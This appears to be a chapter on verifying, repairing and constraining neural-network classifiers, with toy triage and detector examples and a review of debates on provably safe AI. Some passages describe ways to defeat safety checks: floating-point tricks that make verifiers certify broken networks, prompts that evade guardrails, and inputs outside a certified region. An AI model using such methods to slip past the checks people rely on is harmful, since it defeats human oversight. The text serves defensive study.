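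This result shows that the repaired networks satisfy the rule, but a repair must also preserve accuracy. Ma and colleagues did not measure accuracy because the original training and test data are not public. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would also satisfy the rule, but it would never warn a pilot. ProRepair's targeted corrections are unlikely to have produced such a network, but the proofs do not rule it out. Ma and colleagues could have measured how much the advice changed by comparing the old and new networks on random inputs, which requires no training data.

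Ma and colleagues could measure accuracy on image classifiers, but the regions were much smaller, each containing only slight variations of a single image. When 16 pixels of a digit could vary, APRNN had to consider all $2^{16}$ corners of the region. APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average and in one case reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points. ProRepair took less than a second and preserved accuracy. It also repaired 49 of 50 cases in which all 784 pixels could vary, though only by 0.001 each.

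ProRepair uses its verifier in every round, so it can't repair a network over a region the verifier can't handle. It also accepts only boxes as regions. If the triage rule applied only where diastolic blood pressure is below systolic, the engineer would have to enclose that region in a larger box. The repair would then have to prevent the failure for patients who can't exist, too, which might require unnecessary changes to the network.

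### What a failed search proves

Sometimes a repair tool reports that no solution exists. For example, the made-up fire detector, with $h=\max(0,\,t+m-0.5)$, can't satisfy both the rule requiring an alarm at $m\ge 0.9$ and the rule requiring silence at $m\le 0.1$ if the engineer allows only the threshold to change. The lowest value of $h$ in thick smoke is 0.4, so the threshold can't be higher than that. But on a very hot day with $m=0.1$, $h$ reaches 0.6, so the threshold must be higher than 0.6.

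The engineer can easily repair the failure if the weight on temperature is also allowed to change. Lowering that weight from 1 to 0.6 and keeping the old threshold of 0.3 makes $h$ at least 0.4 in thick smoke and at most 0.2 when $m\le 0.1$. The failed search covered only thresholds, so it showed only that no threshold in $\Theta$ repairs the failure.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, too, APRNN's linear program had no solution for some poisoned networks. This proved that no repair existed under APRNN's restrictions on which layers may change and which units must stay active. ProRepair, which has different restrictions, repaired the same networks for the same 50 images.

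If a proof shows that no permitted change to the parameters makes the classifier correct on three particular inputs, no permitted change can make it correct on a region that contains them. The engineer can then stop trying to repair the region with those changes, and either allow more parameters to change or correct the outputs at run time without changing the weights.

A failed search for a repair often does not prove that no repair exists. When 160 pixel values of a colour photograph could vary, ProRepair completed 41 of 50 repair tasks. Repairs may exist for the other nine, because the tool can fail when gradient descent gets stuck or when the verifier's bounds are too loose. Ma and colleagues found that a stronger verifier let the tool handle regions with more dimensions.

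Boetius and colleagues give a clearer example, using linear models that predict where a database stores a record. Each model had to keep its error within a fixed limit. Since a linear model's worst errors are at the ends of its range, the researchers could replace the requirement for all inputs with two constraints for each rule and solve the problem directly. Under the stricter of two limits, this method repaired 72% of the models, while the general-purpose tools SpecRepair and Ouroboros repaired 58% and 30%. SpecRepair therefore failed to repair at least 14% of the models even though a repair existed.

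To show that no classifier of any kind could avoid the failure, an engineer has to prove that the rules contradict each other, leaving some input in the region without an acceptable label. It makes sense to check for this before starting a repair.

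## Preventing the failure at training or at run time

An engineer who can describe a failure in terms of the classifier's input and label can also write software that blocks it. For the triage classifier, this takes one line of code that admits the patient whenever the oxygen deficit $x_1$ is at least 0.8, whatever the score is. No such patient can then be sent home, and proving this doesn't require a solver. The rule would work just as well around a network with billions of weights. It also changes fewer decisions than repair. It relabels only the failures, which make up 1.8% of the square of possible inputs, whereas lowering the weight on $h_2$ to 0.2 relabelled 5%.

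### When a plain rule is enough

In *SaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) compared such rules with a method that builds the constraint into training. One task was to sort songs into five genres, where any Beatles song had to be labelled rock or pop. Another was to decide on loans, where applicants who had no credit history and earned less than \$5,000 had to be refused. The plain rule replaced any forbidden label the classifier chose with the highest-scoring permitted one.

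The rule gave the same guarantee as constrained training. Its accuracy was 83.0% on songs, compared with 80.8% for constrained training, and 78.5% on loans, compared with 78.0%. Its song classifier took a sixth of the time to train. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no advantage on these two tasks.

This result also raises the question of whether SMT certification is necessary. If a solver can reason about a condition such as $x_1\ge 0.8$ over a whole region, software can test it on one input. Z3 found violations of rules A, C and D in the earthquake models, but two if-statements would enforce all three rules, one for A and one for C, which implies D.

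Certification still provides information that the rule doesn't. An UNSAT verdict means the classifier is safe in this region even if someone removes the rule. A SAT verdict may reveal a fault that also affects inputs the rule doesn't cover. With the rule in place, the system admits the patient at $(0.8,\,0.9)$ but sends home an almost identical patient at $(0.79,\,0.9)$, whose score is 0.1. The counterexample points to the weight on $h_2$, and if that weight is lowered to 0.2, the system admits both patients. A solver can also check a long list of rules for an input on which two of them require different labels.

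### Where a plain rule is unavailable

Some conditions are easy to use in a proof but hard to test at run time. For the wildfire detector's blur requirement, the verifier generates the images itself, so each is known to contain a fire. A run-time rule would have to determine this from the image, which is the detector's task. A second network, like the one Cheng and colleagues trained to recognise bends in the road, could test the condition, but it would take time on every image and make its own mistakes.

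An engineer may also have no control over the software around the classifier. For example, a supplier whose network goes into other companies' devices can't be sure that every company will include the rule. A certificate covers every device that runs the same network on inputs prepared in the same way.

Rules about pairs of inputs are harder to enforce because the software processes one input at a time. If the protected feature has only a few values, the software can enforce fairness by running the classifier once for each value and giving the applicant the most favourable result. Two applicants who differ only in that feature then always get the same decision. Enforcing monotonicity in heart rate would require comparing each patient with infinitely many others.

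Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, make these comparisons with a solver. If the score $s$ should never fall as $x_2$ rises, they replace it with its upper envelope,

$$s^u(x_1,x_2)=\max_{x_2'\le x_2}s(x_1,x_2').$$

Each prediction needs one SMT query. The query is much simpler than verifying monotonicity for the whole network, because the solver varies only one feature of one known input.

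In the triage network, the score falls as $x_2$ rises, so the correction's maximum is always at $x_2'=0$, where the score is $x_1$. The corrected classifier therefore ignores heart rate and admits everyone with $x_1\ge 0.2$, which is 80% of the square instead of 47.5%. The lower envelope, which takes the minimum over all faster heart rates, is also monotone, but it admits only patients with $x_1=1$. To choose between the two envelopes, the engineer needs to know which error is catastrophic.

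### Reordering the labels

When a classifier has many labels, forbidding one leaves open which label should replace it. Leino and colleagues make this choice with a self-correcting layer, which they add to the end of the network. It enforces safe-ordering constraints, each of which pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the order of the scores. For each input, the layer works as follows:

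1. Test which input conditions hold, and combine the corresponding ordering conditions.
2. If the network's scores already satisfy them, return the scores unchanged.
3. Otherwise, list the sets of comparisons that would satisfy them. Put the sets that allow the network's top label to stay on top first.
4. Choose the first set that isn't circular. A set that requires both $y_1<y_2$ and $y_2<y_1$, for example, is circular.
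5. Arrange the labels in an order that obeys this set, and give them the network's own scores in that order, from highest to lowest.
6. If every set is circular, return no label.

The earlier ACAS Xu scores of 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500 broke the rule that the first label, "clear of conflict", must not have the lowest score. One way to satisfy the rule is to rank "clear of conflict" above the third label. The layer then returns 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which are the same five numbers in a new order, and the second label still has the highest score.

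If the other aircraft is directly ahead, "clear of conflict" can't have the highest score. Suppose it scores 900 and the other four options score 500, 300, 140 and 100. The layer's sorting procedure then makes the option that scored 500 the new advice. This satisfies the constraint, but the new advice may still be the wrong turn.

The layer's guarantee holds for any network weights. If some order of the scores satisfies all the constraints that apply to an input, the output does too. Otherwise, the layer returns no label. Leino and colleagues considered stopping with an error whenever the scores violate a constraint, but rejected this because an unmanned aircraft needs uninterrupted advice.

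They also prove that the layer never turns a correct label into a wrong one if the constraints allow the correct label to rank first. This condition fails for a healthy patient with a false reading above 0.8. With two labels, the layer acts like the plain rule, so it admits this patient even if the network correctly chose "home".

Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 violated at least one of their constraints. The layer made all 45 safe and left their measured accuracy at 100%. ART, a training method that penalises violations, also made all of them safe, but accuracy fell to about 94%. But the 100% figure is weak evidence about the corrected advice, because the original networks supplied the test labels and no test input had a violation that required a different top label.

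The layer enforced all 500 local robustness constraints on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, and kept accuracy at 99.9%. ART enforced 481, with 96.8% accuracy. Leino and colleagues also tested image classifiers with 100 labels in 20 groups, requiring the five highest-scoring labels to belong to the same group. The original network violated this requirement on about 98% of inputs, and the layer removed every violation without reducing accuracy.

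The layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per input. This delay hardly depends on the network's size, so the relative increase is large for small networks, up to about 12 times the original prediction time for one image classifier. In the worst case, the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Ten constraints with four alternatives each give about a million combinations. In tests with random constraints, adding more had little effect on the time, because the layer can stop at the first combination that works. Leino and colleagues wrote their own search for this step because calls to an SMT solver would have made poor use of the graphics processor.

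### Learning as a constraint problem

Training under the constraint avoids the need for a correction at run time. SaDe, the method of Goyal and colleagues, treats learning as a maximum satisfiability problem, or MaxSMT. The solver looks for model parameters that satisfy every hard constraint and as many soft constraints as possible. For a linear triage model that admits a patient when its score is positive, the hard constraint would be

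$$\forall x_1\in[0.8,1],\;x_2\in[0,1]:\quad w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0.$$

The soft constraints come from the patient records. For example, the score should be above 1 for a patient whom doctors admitted and below $-1$ for one whom they sent home. If doctors sent home a patient with $x_1=0.9$, the solver has to violate that patient's soft constraint, because the hard constraint requires a positive score.

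Solving the whole problem at once became too slow beyond a few dozen training examples, so SaDe uses batches of five. It finds parameters that satisfy the hard constraints and fit the first batch as well as possible. It then uses the gradient of the prediction error to determine which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, and searches for the next solution in a small box in that direction from the current one. If the solver finds nothing there within five seconds, SaDe searches in the opposite direction. Every solution it accepts satisfies the hard constraints, so the final model needs no separate verification.

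Goyal and colleagues also tested SaDe on predicting five kinds of household expense. The total could not exceed the household's income, and spending on going out could not exceed 5% of it. They compared SaDe with ordinary training that penalised violations. For 77.5% of the training examples, a solver could make the penalised model violate a rule by changing each feature by at most a tenth of its range. It found no violations for SaDe's model. SaDe's prediction error was no worse, but the researchers measured it only on households that obeyed the rules, and the data contained 862 violations among 1,000 households. Training with SaDe took about 27 times as long.

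They argue that a simple rule can't handle this task, because there are many ways to reduce the expenses and the two constraints may interfere with each other. But software could first cap spending on going out at 5% of income, then scale all five expenses down in proportion until they fit. If no prediction is negative, the result satisfies both constraints. The difficulty is therefore finding a permitted output that is also accurate.

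SaDe works only for linear models. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) extends it to neural networks by setting the last layer with the solver and the others with gradient descent. It computes a range for each value that enters the last layer and requires the constraint to hold for every combination of values in those ranges. The last layer also receives a direct copy of any input that appears in the constraint, such as $x_1$.

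The resulting networks satisfied all their constraints, but training took 10 to 500 times as long as with other methods. For household expenses, training took about 28 hours instead of four minutes. Accuracy on loan decisions was almost unchanged. On a task with four handwritten digits whose predicted sum had to exceed 10, the network got the whole answer right in 6.6% of cases, compared with 23.9% for an unconstrained network.

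Both methods cover only a bounded range of inputs. By default, each feature's range runs from its lowest to its highest value in the training data, so the guarantee would exclude a patient who is sicker than anyone in the records. Goyal and colleagues leave out rules such as "stop if an object is in front of the car", because recognising the object from pixels is itself a prediction task.

### Limiting the features

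Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, make a network easier to verify by limiting the features that reach its last layer. Let $h$ be all the earlier layers, $g$ the linear last layer, and $l$ and $u$ two much simpler models that compute lower and upper limits for each feature. The new network is

$$f(x)=g\big(\max(l(x),\,\min(u(x),\,h(x)))\big).$$

A verifier can now leave out $h$, however large it is. It searches for an input $x$ in the region and features between $l(x)$ and $u(x)$ that together would produce the failure. If no such pair exists, the proof holds for the real network, because the limits apply to every input. The boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew around harmful texts did not cover every input, since a new text could fall outside them. If the verifier does find a pair (a SAT verdict), the result is inconclusive, because $h$ may never produce those features.

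For the triage network, we could set the lower limit on $h_1$ to $x_1-0.5$ and the upper limit on $h_2$ to 0.15. The limit on $h_1$ changes nothing, because $h_1$ is never below $x_1-0.5$ anyway. When $x_1\ge 0.8$, the score is then at least

$$0.3-0.6\times 0.15=0.21,$$

so the classifier admits the patient. This proof needs no case splits and does not depend on how the earlier layers compute $h_1$ and $h_2$.

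Francobaldi and Lombardi search for a strong counterexample after each ordinary training step, then make the smallest change to the last layer that corrects it. After training, they repeat the search and correction until no counterexample remains. The guarantee holds only if this final stage succeeds within a set number of rounds, which it did for every network in their experiments.

The experiments covered synthetic data, time series, and items that can have several labels at once. On the synthetic data, a network trained without the limits, but on corrected examples, violated the constraints on more than half of the test inputs in the worst cases. SMLE had no violations, and its accuracy was usually close to that of the alternatives. Its predictions took about twice as long as a plain network's.

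The classification constraints in these tests only forbade certain pairs of labels from appearing together, whatever the input. None forbade a label only under certain conditions, as the triage rule does. The researchers also leave protection against floating-point errors to future work.

SMLE was compared with a run-time method that replaces each forbidden output with the most likely permitted one. That method slowed predictions by a factor of up to $2^{13}$, or about 8,000. But most of this slowdown comes from searching for the most likely replacement. Removing the lower-scoring label from each forbidden pair would always give a permitted output and take very little time.

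*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) extended the approach to constraints on pairs of inputs, including monotonicity and fairness, with a redesigned training procedure. All the reported networks satisfied their constraints. In one test, a detector of the handwritten digit zero had to keep its score nearly constant under small pixel changes. SMiLE took 0.03 seconds to predict and verify the labels of the whole test set, compared with 11.20 seconds for CROWN-IBP, a method designed for robustness. With the largest pixel changes, however, SMiLE gave correct and verified labels for 90.6% of images, compared with 99.0% for CROWN-IBP.

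The fairness constraint limits how much the score can change when only a person's race changes, but it does not require the decision to stay the same. For law school admissions, the loosest limit allowed a change of 5, and raising the score from $-2.5$ to $2.5$ raises the probability of admission from 8% to 92%. Two applicants who differ only in race could therefore still get opposite decisions.

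### Choosing between the routes

| Route | What it guarantees | What the engineer needs in advance | Cost | If constraints conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | The system never outputs the forbidden label | A condition that software can test on each input, and a replacement label | Almost none | One rule overrides another, depending on how the code is written |
| Self-correcting layer | The scores satisfy the constraints wherever some order can | Testable input conditions and permitted orders | Less than 1 ms per input in tests | No label for that input |
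| SaDe and DeepSaDe | The constraint holds throughout the chosen input ranges | A formula and the input ranges, before training | Much longer training, sometimes lower accuracy | The solver finds no valid parameters, so there is no model |
| SMLE | The constraint holds throughout the input region, if the final stage succeeds | A formula before training, and a search and correction method for that type of constraint | Extra training, and predictions that take about twice as long | Training ends without a guarantee |

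For a failure like the one in the triage example, the plain rule is the best first choice, and an engineer can add it even to a classifier that a solver has certified. The self-correcting layer is useful when a constraint allows several labels. Constrained training makes more sense when nobody can add a correction at run time, or when the constraint compares two inputs.

Conflicts between constraints are easier to deal with during training, before anyone relies on the classifier. If the self-correcting layer returns no label at run time, the surrounding system needs a safe response.

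## What a certificate covers and what it leaves out

A certificate shows that this classifier, computed in this arithmetic, never produces this failure event on any input in this region, provided the solver made no mistake. A separate proof checker makes the result less dependent on the solver, but it doesn't check whether the classifier, arithmetic, region and event are the right ones. The failure people fear can still happen, even though the proof is valid, if the deployed classifier or its arithmetic is different, if an input falls outside the region, or if the event was defined too narrowly.

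Engineers can easily change a classifier by accident. They often compress a network for a small device by rounding its weights to a limited set of values, which is called quantisation. The repaired triage network, with the weight on $h_2$ lowered to 0.18, gives every patient with an oxygen deficit $x_1\ge 0.8$ a score of at least 0.21, above the threshold of 0.2. If compression rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25, the 0.18 becomes 0.25, and the patient at $(0.8,\,1)$ scores $0.3-0.25\times 0.5=0.175$ and goes home. Real compression uses finer steps, but the compressed network is still a different classifier and needs its own proof. It may also need a different verifier, since *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones.

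### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the device that runs it rounds after almost every operation. A made-up smoke detector shows how much this can matter. It reads the smoke density $m$, between 0 and 1, and raises the alarm when

$$s=\max(0,\;m+10^8)-10^8$$

is at least 0.3. Over the real numbers $s=m$, so a solver easily proves that the detector is never silent when $m\ge 0.9$. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, neighbouring numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart. The device rounds $m+10^8$ back to $10^8$, $s$ comes out as 0, and the detector is silent in any amount of smoke.

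Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a dishonest supplier could build one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) constructs architectures and weights that make an incomplete verifier return wrong results. It also presents an efficient attack on an ordinary pretrained network that a complete verifier had claimed was locally robust around certain inputs. The attack found nearby inputs that disproved the claim.

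*Getting a-Round Guarantees* points out that Jia and Rinard's attack started from synthetic images, so the inputs they found lie outside the certified radius of any real test image. The certified radius is the distance from an image within which its label is supposed to stay the same. The later attack, in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, starts from unaltered test images and finds misclassified inputs within their certified radius.

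One remedy is to prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. For a sum of $n$ products $w_ix_i$, a standard bound on the error is about

$$n\,u\sum_i|w_ix_i|,$$

where $u\approx 6\times 10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. With 1,250 products of size 1, the bound is 0.09, nearly half of the triage threshold. With products of size 0.01, it is 0.0009. Actual errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

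Another remedy is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each value, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For the detector above, it gives a score between 0 and 8. A verifier that used these limits would return "unknown", which is correct but unhelpful. Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations.

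### Patients off the scale and fires without smoke

The triage certificate covers only patients whose heart-rate excess $x_2$ is at most 1. A patient with a faster heart rate might have $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=1.5$. The repaired network then computes $h_1=0.05$ and $h_2=1$, so the score is $0.05-0.18=-0.13$ and the network sends the patient home. The certificate is still correct because this patient is outside the region, which the engineer drew without expecting anyone this ill.

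Software can prevent this by checking each reading against the limits of the region and sending any patient outside them to a doctor. The check works because the region is a box. Each certified region for the wildfire detector contains images of only one recorded background, so almost every new image would fail such a check.

A failure can also happen inside the region if nobody specified it. The first toy fire detector, with $h=\max(0,\,t+m-0.5)$, has a certificate that it is never silent in thick smoke, but it can miss an alcohol fire, which gives off almost no smoke. At a temperature of $t=0.7$ and a smoke density of $m=0$, $h$ is 0.2, below the alarm threshold of 0.3. Even a specified failure may be missed if the formula uses a poor proxy for it, such as an oxygen reading that looks normal in a critically ill patient.

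An engineer can rely less on foresight by specifying when the dangerous label is allowed and forbidding it everywhere else. The hospital might allow "home" only when $x_1\le 0.3$ and $x_2\le 0.5$. The failure event then includes every other combination of readings, even those nobody had considered. The drawback is that the classifier would have to admit patients across at least 85% of the square of possible inputs. This approach also doesn't help with dangers that don't show up in either reading.

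### A correct label in a system that fails

A patient can still go home after a classifier outputs "admit". Suppose the oxygen clip gives a falsely healthy reading for one critically ill patient in 10,000, the software loses one "admit" message in 10,000, and staff wrongly overrule one "admit" label in 100. About 102 of every 10,000 critically ill patients then go home. If the classifier has passed 10,000 random tests on such patients, its own failures would send home at most about three more, with 95% confidence. A certificate would rule out the classifier's failures but would not prevent the other 102.

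The hospital would do better to work on the overruled labels first. Classifier errors matter more if an attacker can choose the inputs, because even a very rare error could then happen every time.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives an example of a proof that covers only one part of a system. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

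### Dickson's five points

Dickson uses the Mars example to argue against much more ambitious plans. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems*, and David Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose formal guarantees that AI systems will not cause specified kinds of harm. Dickson doubts that such guarantees will be available soon for the threats that matter most. He has five reasons:

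1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. Developers of self-driving cars use formal verification, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.
2. The most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, Dickson thinks we would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes.
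3. A simulation also needs detailed data about its starting state. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years of work and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
4. AI will help to find proofs, but modelling and specification are the harder parts. Experts have already spent millions of hours on them, so adding AI systems of human ability may not be enough. Help from superhuman AI would come too late.
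5. A proof about a physical machine is hard for an outsider to use. Even if the reasoning is correct, someone has to confirm that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. With a chatbot on a remote server, the user can't inspect it at all.

Dickson still expects formal verification to make software, cars and drones safer. His objection is to promises about outcomes in the world.

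### The replies

Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design ones whose safety can be verified. In his view, people who cite the difficulty of verifying general software overlook this. He also said that he and Tegmark mostly want proofs of simpler things, such as that a program has no security holes.

For DNA synthesis, Omohundro would build a machine that accepts only sequences carrying a digital signature from a database of safe sequences or from a review committee. The proof would cover the signature check, and people would still judge which sequences are safe. An engineer similarly replaces "critically ill" with the formal condition $x_1\ge 0.8$. Another commenter made a similar point against Dickson, who had criticized a demand for proof that arbitrary DNA is safe. The actual proposal was to prove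 narrower properties, such as that a machine can't make certain known pathogens.

Omohundro also compared AI safety with bridge building. Bridges that follow engineers' precise design rules rarely collapse, and a proof assistant could check that a design follows every rule. A commenter objected that these rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeyed all the rules and collapsed anyway. This objection is weaker within the region a classifier certificate covers, because the solver has already searched that whole region for inputs that cause the specified failure, but it applies in full outside the region.

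Others disputed how strong the proposed guarantees were. One commenter pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven bound on the probability of harm. Dickson answered that even a bound of 1% on the chance of producing a pathogen would be of little interest, particularly if people were trying to misuse the machine.

Another commenter cited a 2015 verification of ACAS X, the aircraft system that includes ACAS Xu, as evidence that the methods are mature. Someone replied that the model assumed aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults. Both are right, because the proof is useful to engineers but depends on assumptions that other people have to check.

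In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success with designing for proof. His team automatically converted the algorithm that a trained network had learned into Python code and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He called this a toy example, and addition has an exact definition, which "critically ill" lacks. He also argued that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without a quantitative safety bound. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and wants it in a varied research portfolio, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

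### Which points apply to a single classifier

Dickson's first two points apply to a classifier only when someone turns the certificate into a claim about the world. A solver can prove that no input with $x_1\ge 0.8$ receives the label "home" because that is a statement about numbers. Proving that no critically ill patient goes home would require a model of the body, the clip and the hospital.

A certificate mostly removes the need for accurate starting data, because it covers every state in the region, whereas a simulation starts from one state that must be known accurately. Nobody has to know a patient's oxygen deficit before the proof is made. If the sensor clip gives a false reading, the error is in the sensor, and the classifier still handles that reading as proved.

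Dickson accepts that AI can help with the proofs, and the second-place verifier in the 2026 competition, which was built with an AI programming tool, supports this view. But people still have to choose the region and the failure event, and he expects AI to help least with that choice.

Cryptographic hashes partly address his worry about identifying the machine. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and an engineer can compute one for the certified network and one for the installed network. If the hashes match, the weights are almost certainly the same. This doesn't identify the sensor or the chip, and someone who uses the classifier through a website can't make the comparison.

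### Verification beside other methods

In 2018, Christiano considered three ways to make a system reliable in the worst case: verification, adversarial training and transparency. He was mainly concerned with "malign" failures, in which a system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He called a failure "benign" if the system handles a new situation badly. A missed wildfire is benign in this sense, even if it kills many people. Christiano thought that eliminating all benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, but certifying a classifier against one named event is a more modest aim.

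Some failures may be too hard for adversarial training to find. Christiano gives an example in which finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would then reach about the 24th failure, and a thousand years would add only ten more, but the 40th might still occur in real use.

Verification could rule out failures that a search for them misses, but Christiano saw two obstacles. The first is that proofs about large models are extremely hard to find, though he thought this might be manageable if developers train the model to be easy to verify and the property holds by a comfortable margin. He considered the second, specification, to be worse because nobody knows how to write down what a malign failure is. A commenter agreed that this seemed fatal unless developers combined verification with other methods. For a classifier with a named failure event, someone has already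 written the specification, so the remaining question is how well it matches the harm.

Christiano also explained how adversarial search relates to proof. An adversary looks for a bad input. Listing every input with its acceptable output would prove that none exists, but the list would be exponentially long. The proof can be much shorter if we give the adversary more freedom, as linear bound propagation does. In the repaired triage network, for example, we can let the adversary choose any $h_2$ from 0 to $0.5x_2$, a range that includes the true value but also values that no patient produces. With the weight on $h_2$ at 0.18, the score is at least $x_1-0.5x_2-0.09x_2=x_1-0.59x_2$, which is never below 0.21 in the region. The adversary can't cause the failure even with this extra freedom, so no real patient can either.

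He suggested that the same idea might allow a form of verification that doesn't need a formula for harm. Developers would extend an outside judge of catastrophes to cover these impossible cases, then search for cases it rejects. He acknowledged that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would not be a certificate in the usual sense.

Transparency means looking inside the model to understand why it behaves as it does. Christiano thought it more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. Training makes a model competent only through the parts that are active on training data, so a malign failure would have to use some of those parts, and researchers could look for it there. A benign failure, such as a fire detector missing burning alcohol because its training data included none, could leave no sign in those parts.

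### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

If a proof is out of reach, researchers can try to estimate the probability

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{Bad}(x,f(x))\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs expected in use. Random testing can't measure $p$ when it is one in a billion. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose to calculate it from the network's internal structure, for example by modelling how the values in each layer vary and carrying that model forward to the output. They call this tail-risk estimation, because it concerns the rare outputs at the far end of the distribution. Developers could then train the network to reduce the estimate.

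Someone still has to recognise a catastrophe, so the method needs a detector, but the detector can be surprisingly bad. Suppose that it flags every kind of catastrophe with probability at least $r$, and that an output is flagged with total probability $q$. Then $q\ge rp$, which gives

$$p\le\frac{q}{r}.$$

One advocate suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. With such a detector, showing that $p$ is at most one in a billion would require showing that $q$ is at most $10^{-15}$. Testing could not establish a bound that small, so the result would depend entirely on the accuracy of the calculation.

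Suppose the scores of critically ill patients follow a bell curve whose mean is five standard deviations above the threshold. The probability that such a patient scores below the threshold and is sent home is then about 3 in 10 million. But if one patient in 1,000 belongs to a group with the same spread and a mean only two standard deviations above the threshold, the true probability is about 80 times higher. This group would be hard to notice because, in a sample of 10,000 patients, 13 or 14 from the main group would score less than two standard deviations above the threshold, and the hidden group would add only about five.

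A certificate would still hold if the region contained a hidden group of inputs or if an attacker chose inputs from it, whereas either can make the estimate badly wrong. However, the estimate might work for networks that no solver can handle, though the same advocate expects the calculation to be very hard even for a single pass through a network, which is all a classifier needs.

Another option is to run the detector while the system is in use, and to retrain the system whenever the detector catches a catastrophe. This requires a safe action to take in the meantime, such as calling a doctor in the case of a triage system. It would not work for an aircraft about to collide, because there is no time to wait.

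### An incompleteness theorem for guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has argued that no set of guardrails can be secure against every prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. NIST's announcement presented the result as a proof that a fixed set of guardrails is not robust against all adversarial prompts.

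Vassilev considers a policy that prohibits infinitely many prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose a number $n$, and consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are only finitely many shorter algorithms, so the statement is true of infinitely many prohibited prompts $x$.
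2. Write a program that goes through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. The program has a fixed part and a part that stores $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, an algorithm much shorter than $n$ bits would have produced it, and the statement would be false. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement for any prohibited prompt, although the statement is often true.

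Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from this. The unprovable statement concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail doesn't need that information to block the prompt. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is useless, but no prompt can evade it, even though the theorem is true of its checker too. Vassilev also defines the prohibited set as the prompts that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks, so by definition no prompt in this set evades the policy. His program also has to go through the prohibited prompts one by one, which assumes a way to tell which prompts are prohibited.

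Vassilev extends the argument to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. But the number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table with the right decision for each one would, in principle, be a perfect guardrail. Nobody could build this table, because even prompts of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, would need about $10^{143}$ entries. That is a strong practical objection, but it has nothing to do with incompleteness. One branch of the finite proof also covers the case where the statement is false for every prohibited prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied there because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but a checker should reject false statements anyway.

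His practical conclusion may still be right. Language is ambiguous enough that attackers keep finding new ways to disguise a request, and he cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. NIST reports his advice, which is good whether or not the theorem supports it. He recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly, so that a successful attack takes more resources than attackers have.

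A certificate limited to a region can be true even if, as Vassilev claims, no finite set of guardrails can resist every prompt. That claim concerns all prompts and everything that a policy prohibits, whereas a certificate for a guardrail's last layer concerns only the points in one box and one comparison between a score and a threshold. An attacker can defeat the guardrail with a harmful prompt whose activation falls outside the box without making the certificate false.

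### What computability theory does rule out

Other results from 2026 establish firmer limits, but for programs that can run forever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads a program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe to run if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. More generally, a program can run any computation first and open the safe only if the computation stops. A method that could certify every safe program could then confirm every computation that never stops. Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no method can do this.

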